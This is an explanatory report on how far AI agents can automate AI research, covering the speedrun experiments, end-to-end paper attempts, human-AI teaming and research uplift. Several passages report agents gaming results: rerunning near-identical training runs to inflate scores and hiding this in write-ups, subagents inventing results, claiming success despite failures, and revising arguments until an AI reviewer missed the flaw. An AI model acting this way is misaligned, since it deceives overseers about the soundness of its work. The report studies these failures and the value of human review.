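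None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models had mostly similar ideas, but the better models tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the code, and removed changes that no longer helped. When Fable 5 stopped finding gains from single changes, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

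Such pairs don't fit the apple-picking model well, because it treats each improvement as independent. They also suggest that how far an agent gets depends as much on how well it runs experiments as on how original its ideas are, so a poor set-up could be mistaken for a limit of the AI model.

People stall too. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the human record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 before falling by another 20%. An agent that finds nothing for a few days may be permanently stuck, or it may be on a temporary plateau like that one.

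### A jump or a lasting acceleration

In the apple-picking model, each generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress. The agents collect the easy improvements newly within their reach, and people then continue at their old pace, finding the same fraction of what remains for each unit of spending. In the example, raising the agents' reach from 40% to 80% gives a jump equal to about 0.74 units of human work. By contrast, in both the task model and models that treat AI systems as additional researchers, better AI brings a lasting increase in speed.

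A developer that releases models every few months would still see faster progress on average, as long as each model reached further than the last. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together, partly because companies also keep improving the software around their models. Smooth progress is therefore not evidence against their account, which makes the account harder for outsiders to test.

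For AI research, the improvements that agents find can also raise the reach of the next generation. Cunningham and Shetty write this as

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\beta\,(a_t-\bar a)$$

where a_t is the share of all improvements found so far, ā is the minimum needed to build a useful agent, and β is the amount of reach that each further improvement adds. If f(λ) is the density of improvements at the edge of the agents' reach, progress sustains itself when βf(λ) is greater than 1.

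Suppose improvements are spread evenly, so that the density is 1, and a new generation reaches 10 percentage points further than the one before. If β is 0.5, the next generations add 5 points, then 2.5, and the total gain, including the first 10 points, never exceeds 20. If β is 1.5, they add 15 points, then 22.5, with each jump larger than the last.

The condition assumes that people haven't already found the improvements just beyond the agents' reach. If people have found half of them, the equations imply that each extension of reach yields half as much new improvement, so β has to exceed 2. In this model, a long history of human work on an algorithm therefore makes a self-sustaining process harder to start.

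Nobody has measured β or the density of improvements. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that the density varies across AI research. They expect few easy improvements in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because it takes so long to learn whether a change works at full scale. They expect more in prompts and in the software around a model, where changes are easy to test. This guess fits METR's (2026) June report that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress is easy to verify. Agents do worse on the many research questions where progress is harder to verify.

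Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improvement version of the model a proof of concept and list several things it leaves out. It doesn't limit the computing power for experiments, so it may overstate how fast agents can make the easy improvements. It also ignores the help AI gives people, which could speed up human research between jumps. METR's researchers regard the link between better models and faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of any such forecast.

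The model also assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy finds for agents, but a two-week experiment from May 2026 suggests that they do. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 training runs on the same step-counting track. The agents failed to improve on the baseline when the rules allowed only new ideas. When allowed to read other people's submissions, they combined and tuned the published methods, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human figure of 2,990.

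The human record had overtaken the agents partway through, and the new human methods let the agents pull ahead again. Prime Intellect's staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. If human discoveries regularly make new improvements possible, agents can make further gains without a new generation of models, and the people doing the hard research become more valuable as agents get better at using their results.

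## Which parts of research still need people

The agents on the NanoGPT speedrun worked towards a score that people had chosen. In most AI research, someone first has to choose a question and design a test, then write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results, decide whether to change course and write up the findings. AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

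Experience at OpenAI broadly fits that expectation. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and OpenAI used these categories to classify the output of its researchers' coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. This could mean that agents plan badly, or that people prefer to do the planning themselves. Finding out which would require letting an agent run a whole project.

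### Giving an agent the whole project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations on two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent gets a paper's central question and writes its own paper without seeing the original. Researchers who wrote the original then grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

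One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was how to build a detector for changes in the character of the data going into a tabular foundation model, a general model for making predictions from tables.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 of API credit for its own running costs, further credit for GPU experiments, and full access to the web. The graders had helped set these budgets and written the questions without hinting at promising approaches. During the runs, people fixed a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for more readable drafts, but both graders rejected the papers.

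| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias could have lowered the scores, but it can't easily explain the faults that AI reviewers found in the same papers, or the agents' failure to stay within the conference's nine-page limit.

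A shortage of API credit doesn't explain the result either. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235. The original researchers did have much more time and used far more GPU hours, although the agents only had to answer one question from each paper. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the tabular-data question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, Codex. The model spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and made most of the same mistakes.

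*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) measured how much of a human discovery AI agents could recover. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

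On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training. Owen and Bye got a figure of 15% when they compared scores after similar training times and counted only changes within the task's scope. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

This test covers only one discovery. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the result may understate what an unrestricted model could do.

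### Choosing a question and designing a test

In both tests people chose the question, and at OpenAI they still set the research priorities. The technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers had worked out some solutions with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. The researchers may give themselves too much credit, but the difference between the teams suggests agents already contribute ideas in some areas.

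Agents can propose sensible answers once they have a question. Both graders in the shadow evaluations said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But a proposal can look better than it is. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. For a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Ratings then fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the AI ideas lost their lead. Those models are now old, but the drop is a reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas.

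The shadow agents had more trouble designing tests. They used small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples and dropped a hypothesis when such a test found nothing. Small tests often miss real effects. If each test has a 30% chance of detecting one, an agent with three sound hypotheses will reject all three about a third of the time. The agents also began with their most ambitious ideas, so these early rejections left them with the least interesting ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better because it found a dataset containing a real change, but its experiments were also too small.

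Agents can fail to find a better method even when they have a good test. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five published papers, removed each paper's new method, and gave agents the data, the scoring code and the older methods for comparison. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models would probably do better.

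### Coding and running experiments

Engineering is the part of research that agents come closest to doing alone. The shadow agents debugged their hardware, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Nearly all the co-authors Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

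OpenAI's researchers also rely on agents for troubleshooting. Several of its teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

On assigned research tasks, however, agents at OpenAI still fail more often than they succeed. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also counted a brief correction the same as a full rescue. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the share of such tasks that agents complete on their own at 35%, up from 13% in March.

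Success rates vary widely between tasks. The table combines three of OpenAI's rates with a hypothetical calculation in which people check every result, each check takes a fifth as long as the task, and people redo every failed task from the beginning.

| Task | Agents' success rate | Human time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 41% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 85% |
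| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% | 95% |

On these assumptions, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would save almost no human work. The saving would be larger if people could fix most failed attempts with a short correction, and smaller if mistakes were hard to find, as they sometimes are. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct.

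Agents can also struggle to carry out a method they already know. Owen and Bye repeated their test with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra rebuilt part of SDPO and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the published gain even when given the text of the paper, so better ideas alone would not have been enough for the agents to succeed.

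### Interpreting results and changing course

The shadow agents were good at catching small mistakes. Each main agent could hand work to subagents. The subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agents caught every case. When a new experiment seemed to reverse the tabular-data paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

The agents were much worse at deciding what a set of experiments established. After a few tests failed to detect changes in the data, the agent working on tabular data argued that the model's internal workings contained no usable signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

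More seriously, both of Owen and Bye's main agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable cheating, possibly because their shadow agents had to satisfy a reviewer, while Owen and Bye's agents had a number to maximise.

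The shadow agents failed most clearly when a project needed a new direction. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It then spent the rest of its time refining a negative result, even though it could have started over with a fresh subagent.

In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. It listed the worst faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient, and both agents cited its favourable verdicts in their final reports.

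Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. These two cases therefore don't show that AI can already judge research and only has trouble acting on the verdict.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra report that three of their four attempts at autonomous research failed during implementation or evaluation, and that their agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures.

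Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents locked themselves into early conclusions. Lock-in might have a simple remedy, such as handing the project to a fresh agent every day, but a lack of creativity would be harder to fix. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed.

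Improving the software around the model is not an easy fix either. After some trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to redesign the agents' software to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done, and none of the changes seemed to address the underlying problems.

### Writing up

Agents can produce a complete paper, but people still have to work out what it establishes. Both graders found the shadow papers hard to follow. The personas paper had no main-text figures and cited 16 sources, while the human version had 15 main-text figures and cited 52 sources. In Owen and Bye's test, both write-ups gave long descriptions of methods that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods.

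AI-written papers have nevertheless passed peer review. Three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 went to reviewers at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Passing review is weak evidence of good research. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that a developer can submit many easily produced papers and report only the successes.

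### A lasting advantage or one more skill

Research judgement could remain a human strength because it is hard to train. A coding agent can find out within minutes whether its program runs, but a researcher may wait months to learn whether a question was worth asking. Judgement could also be a skill that improves with each model but lags behind coding.

In Anthropic's comparison of next-step research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview's choice beat the human's 64% of the time, which supports the view that AI judgement is improving. The strength of this evidence depends on which decisions the comparison included. For example, a sample with many decisions that people later regretted would favour the model even if people usually chose well. The result is also compatible with the failures in the shadow evaluations, because an agent can pick good next steps within an approach without noticing that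 the approach itself has failed.

In OpenAI's figures, the odds that an agent would complete a four-to-eight-hour task alone rose 3.6-fold from March to October. If the odds rose by the same factor again by May 2027, agents would complete about two thirds of these tasks. This projection could easily be wrong, because researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

High reliability is much further off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks of about nine minutes. On METR's benchmark tasks, Mythos Preview reached 80% at about four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the times of generally skilled programmers, and specialists can be far faster. Naam also finds that the task length at which agents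 at OpenAI reach 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts had implied.

Some developers are trying to train judgement directly. According to Inc. Russia, the London company Inherent trained an agent called Faraday by grading its choices of experiment as well as its conclusions. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the company's own test, in which an agent must reconstruct the experiment behind a missing chart in a published paper. Success would show that an agent can plan a sound experiment when the question and method are known, but not that it can find a question worth asking.

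More computation has helped less with judgement than with other parts of the work. In the shadow evaluations, trial runs without extended reasoning had worse literature reviews and writing than the final runs, but both sets had the same basic failures. Owen and Bye, however, say that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

AI's judgement on single decisions will probably keep improving along with its other skills. The trend for whole projects is unclear, because the published tests cover too few generations of models under the same conditions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer models. According to iXBT, one of OpenAI's pre-training researchers still claimed to be better than AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

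A lasting gap in judgement would slow AI research only as far as progress depends on open-ended questions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the shadow-evaluation team argue that faster progress on work with a measurable target, such as making models more efficient, won't lead to broad self-improvement. They accept that the kind of research they tested may not be essential to frontier progress. If AI companies can get most of what they want by improving measurable scores, they will need human judgement mainly to choose which scores to improve.

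## Whether people and AI together do better than AI alone

Even good human judgement can slow a project down, because the AI has to wait for it. Adding people to an AI system helps only if their contributions outweigh this delay and the errors they introduce.

Suppose AI alone takes a time t to finish a piece of research, and a share q of its results is sound. Involving people adds a delay w and changes the sound share to q′, which reflects both the errors people fix and the good results they spoil. The team produces sound results faster than AI alone when

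$$\frac{q'}{q}>1+\frac{w}{t}$$

The left side measures how much people improve the results, and the right side measures how much they slow the work. As AI gets faster, t shrinks. If people take as long as before, they have to improve the results by more and more to justify the wait.

For example, suppose AI needs ten days for a project and people need another two to review it. Without review, 40% of the results are sound. Reviewers correct enough mistakes to raise this to 80%. The table shows how many sound results 100 days of work produce as the AI speeds up.

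| AI time per project | Review time per project | AI alone | AI with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2 days | 4 | 6.7 |
| 2 days | 2 days | 20 | 20 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 40 | 26.7 |

At first, a team with human reviewers produces two thirds more sound results than AI alone in the same time. Once the AI works ten times as fast, the team works only four times as fast, because review now takes up most of its time. The team then produces a third fewer sound results than AI alone, even though review still doubles the share of results that are sound.

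If the projects are independent, the AI can start the next one while people review the last. In the bottom row, reviewers could then check half of the projects and let the rest through unchecked, which would give 60 sound results in total. Waiting reduces output mainly when each step depends on the one before, for example when nobody can choose the next experiment until someone has interpreted the last.

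In the task model, developers allocate work well, so a team never does worse than AI alone. Real teams often don't know whether a person or the AI is better at a given task.

### Experiments with people, AI and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on real teams. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

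| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were stronger alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was stronger alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks that involve making a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

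One of the experiments illustrates why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. It used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

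The problem persists with newer AI. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different experiments from the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, teams again beat people alone, by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 cases where the experimenters had also tested AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

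These results apply only partly to research. The systems in the 2024 analysis are much older than today's agents, and about 85% of its effect sizes come from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Research projects can take months and don't offer a fixed set of options. The analysis also excludes tasks that either people or AI can't do alone. Open-ended research may still be such a task for AI, given how badly agents did when Kirgis and colleagues gave them whole projects.

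Researchers also tend to give AI some parts of the work and do the rest themselves. Only three of the experiments from 2020 to 2023 divided the work this way in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the range of uncertainty included a sizeable loss. In the 2026 update, teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

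The finding about relative strength probably matters most for AI research. It suggests that letting people make the final decision leads to worse decisions once AI is better at making them, and that people may be slow to notice when AI has become better.

### Human–computer teams in chess

Chess has a longer record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the computers. He also wrote that Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer,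 was no match for a strong player with a laptop.

Human–computer chess teams could still beat machines eight years after a machine had beaten the best human player. Their advantage faded during the 2010s, with no single match marking its end, probably because programs became better than people even in the slow, strategic positions where human advice had been most useful. A person who overrules a much stronger program is usually wrong, and Cotra notes that the human partner now does best by never overruling it.

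Research may not follow the same course as chess. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result within hours, so programs can learn from millions of games against themselves, and anyone can measure whether a human partner still helps. In research, people have to decide what counts as success, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was good. If people stopped adding anything to AI research, it could take a long time to establish that.

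### Research with and without people

Some AI research does have a clear score, like chess. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic on this kind of research. Groups of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models out of ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on several benchmarks and disqualified any method that damaged its general abilities.

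For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the agents' and researchers' results as directly comparable. The agents could see how each method scored and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations of that error above the true value.

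The agents were cheap, however. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for their experiments. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to comparing AI alone with a team. They started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

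In this test, the human teammate contributed a single idea, which the agents could abandon after a fair try. A researcher who watched the results and suggested changes might have helped more. The extra idea may also have added little because the agents had already read many published human ideas before they began. When Chen and colleagues removed this reading from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% with it, though each figure comes from one run. People had also chosen the faults, selected the benchmarks and set the rules.

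One example from mathematics is Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a group of agents that a mathematician can direct while the agents work. The system can also run alone, and *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both uses. With no human input beyond the question, it solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. This was a record at the time, and the Gemini model behind the system had solved 19%.

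The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. One set of agents wrote a proof, and an AI reviewer found a flaw in it. Lackenby thought the proof's strategy was very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. After he explained how, the system wrote a complete proof. He concluded that it "works best when the user is familiar with the area".

The case shows how a team can succeed where both partners are stuck, but it doesn't measure how much the person added. Nobody ran the same problem repeatedly without Lackenby to find out whether the agents would have repaired the proof themselves. Zheng and colleagues also chose which cases to present, and they mention that other mathematicians found the system less useful. The FrontierMath score can't show how much Lackenby added either, because it comes from different problems, each with a known final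 answer.

People may also contribute by disagreeing with one another. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students from various disciplines and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers go with discussion of racial or gender inequality. They scored the predictions from −1 to 1. The average model matched or outperformed the average person on most tasks, and on one of the harder tasks it scored 0.40 while the average person scored 0.13.

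Pooling predictions helped people more than it helped the models. On the simpler task about race, the pooled human prediction scored 0.58 and the pooled AI prediction 0.48, although individual people and individual models had scored almost the same on average. The models' errors were too similar to cancel out. A group of both people and models might therefore beat either group alone, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

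A decisive experiment would give the same open question to people, to AI and to a team of both, with equal budgets and judges who didn't know who had produced each answer. A small pilot by Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, had some of these elements. It gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. An automated system got the same problem and wrote a complete draft in the time that remained. But nobody scored the papers, so the pilot doesn't show whether the teams or the automated system did better research.

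The study suggests why teams may get less from AI than their members do individually. All three teams had trouble reading and combining what their tools produced. Observers logged 33 uses of AI and recorded no decision to accept, change or reject the output in 27 of them. The observers may have missed some decisions, but two teams admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team stopped using AI to design its experiment. Each person worked in a private conversation that colleagues couldn't see, which made it harder to share the work of checking. The short deadline may have caused much of this, and the study had no teams without AI for comparison.

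### When review falls behind

The same problem can develop over months in an ordinary company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got merged into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers over 28 months.

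By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that rise may have had other causes, and a more cautious estimate of AI's effect is 1.46-fold. The company had also grown, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
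| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company avoided most of the waiting by letting more code through without human review. Together, the figures imply that the number of pull requests merged without human review rose roughly ninefold. When people did review AI-written code, it took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than other code of similar size by the same developers.

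The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have been an adequate substitute for human ones, or much of the human review may have been catching few serious mistakes. Any damage may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues note that their measures miss incidents, many defects and code that is hard to maintain.

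*On Autopilot?* (2026) compares open-source pull requests made by people, by AI and by the two together. The joint pull requests closed fastest, but most of them closed without an explicit review. Some of the speed of human–AI teams may therefore come from skipping checks.

Research is harder to check than most software because a weak experiment can run without errors, whereas a program that fails its tests is clearly wrong. Zheng and colleagues note that an AI system can write a 20-page attempt at a proof in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. A research organisation that reviewed everything would soon wait much longer than the software company did. If it skipped review, the absence of obvious failures would be weaker evidence that the work was sound than it is in software.

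### Keeping people for speed or for checking

People may be worth keeping in AI research because they speed it up, or because someone has to check it even if checking slows it down. An argument that people have become a bottleneck applies only to the first reason.

The value of human review depends on how much harm unsound results do. The earlier example counted only sound results, which treats unsound ones as harmless. In its bottom row, 100 days of AI work produced 40 sound results and 60 unsound ones, while the work with human review produced about 27 and 7. Suppose each unsound result wastes a quarter of the value of a sound one, because other people or agents build on it. Both arrangements are then worth about 25 sound results. If the harm is greater, human review is worthwhile even though the AI has to wait for it.

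Reviewers can also save time if they know where to look. Suppose the AI could identify the half of its projects that contain every mistake reviewers would correct. Reviewing only those would give 40 sound results and 10 unsound ones in 100 days. AI alone would give as many sound results but six times as many unsound ones. Reviewing a random half would give only 30 sound results and 20 unsound ones. Lackenby had this kind of help, because an AI reviewer had already found the weak point in the proof. The co-mathematician also marks passages where its reviewers got stuck.

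This works only for mistakes that the AI can detect. Zheng and colleagues describe agents that kept revising a faulty argument until the AI reviewer no longer saw the fault, and people also found the resulting text hard to untangle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general danger in AI safety research. Much of that research involves judgements with no clear test, and automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Human review would then slow the research and could still leave everyone wrongly confident in the result.

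Developers may be tempted to drop human oversight if it slows AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Many described an early stage in which AI speeds up research but human oversight still limits the pace. One professor predicted that once people become the bottleneck, companies will try to remove them "by all means".

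Delays from human review are easy to measure, but the errors that reviewers would have caught may be found much later or never. The software company's official target tracked the growth in merged code but not the fall in human review. An AI developer that judged its progress similarly could remove its human reviewers while their checks were still worth the delay.

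## How much AI speeds up research now

An AI company can count its merged code every day, but it can't tell from that count how much sooner AI will make its next model ready. Estimates made in 2026 put the uplift from AI anywhere from 1.4x to about 12x, largely because they measure different things. An engineer may finish one task four times as fast without getting four times as much useful work done in a week. A company whose researchers all doubled their output would probably not improve its models twice as fast.

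Tadepalli points out that each developer reports different statistics and that there is no agreed measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting by AI companies or hardware vendors on how much research they have automated or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

### From a faster task to faster progress

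Uplift on a task has to pass through three steps before it becomes AI progress, and it usually shrinks at each one.

By Amdahl's law, speeding up a task makes a researcher more productive only to the extent that the task took up her time. She also plans, reads results and waits for experiments to finish. AI agents also fail at some tasks. Naam notes that agents at OpenAI succeeded without human help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but she may have needed only two.

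Research needs chips as well as researchers, so research effort rises by a smaller percentage than researchers' productivity does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of research. If a company spends its budget well, a 1% increase in any input raises research effort by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. Otherwise, the company could do more research for the same money by moving funds from one input to another. Making researchers 1% more productive would therefore raise research effort by about a third of 1%.

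Finally, duplicated work means that extra effort may not speed up progress in proportion. If u is the gain in researchers' productivity, s is labour's share of the cost and θ is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1% of extra effort, the overall speed-up is

$$u^{s\theta}$$

The table shows a hypothetical case in which AI makes coding four times as fast, and coding previously took up half of a researcher's week.

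| Step | Speed-up | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task | 4 | AI writes the code |
| Researcher's whole week | 1.6 | Coding took half of her time |
| Research effort | 1.17 | Labour is a third of research cost |
| AI progress | 1.08 | Progress rises with the square root of effort |

A fourfold gain on the task speeds up progress by 8%. Even if coding filled the whole week and nobody duplicated any work, the gain would be only 59%, because chips would still account for two thirds of the cost.

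The result could also be too low. AI can save computing time as well as researchers' time, for example by catching a bug before a training run starts or by rewriting code so that each experiment runs faster, but the calculation counts only researchers' time. It also assumes that labour's share of the cost stays the same however productive people become, but if chips are hard to replace with labour, each further increase in productivity will help less.

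Economists have tried to estimate how well labour substitutes for experimental compute in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or twice both.

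### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure how much AI speeds up individual tasks without relying on developers' own estimates. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

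The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers were using tools from early 2025 on code they already knew thoroughly. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more relevant today. A 20% cut in time would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If researchers at AI companies overestimate by the same factor, a reported fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether the factor applies to other people and newer tools.

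METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

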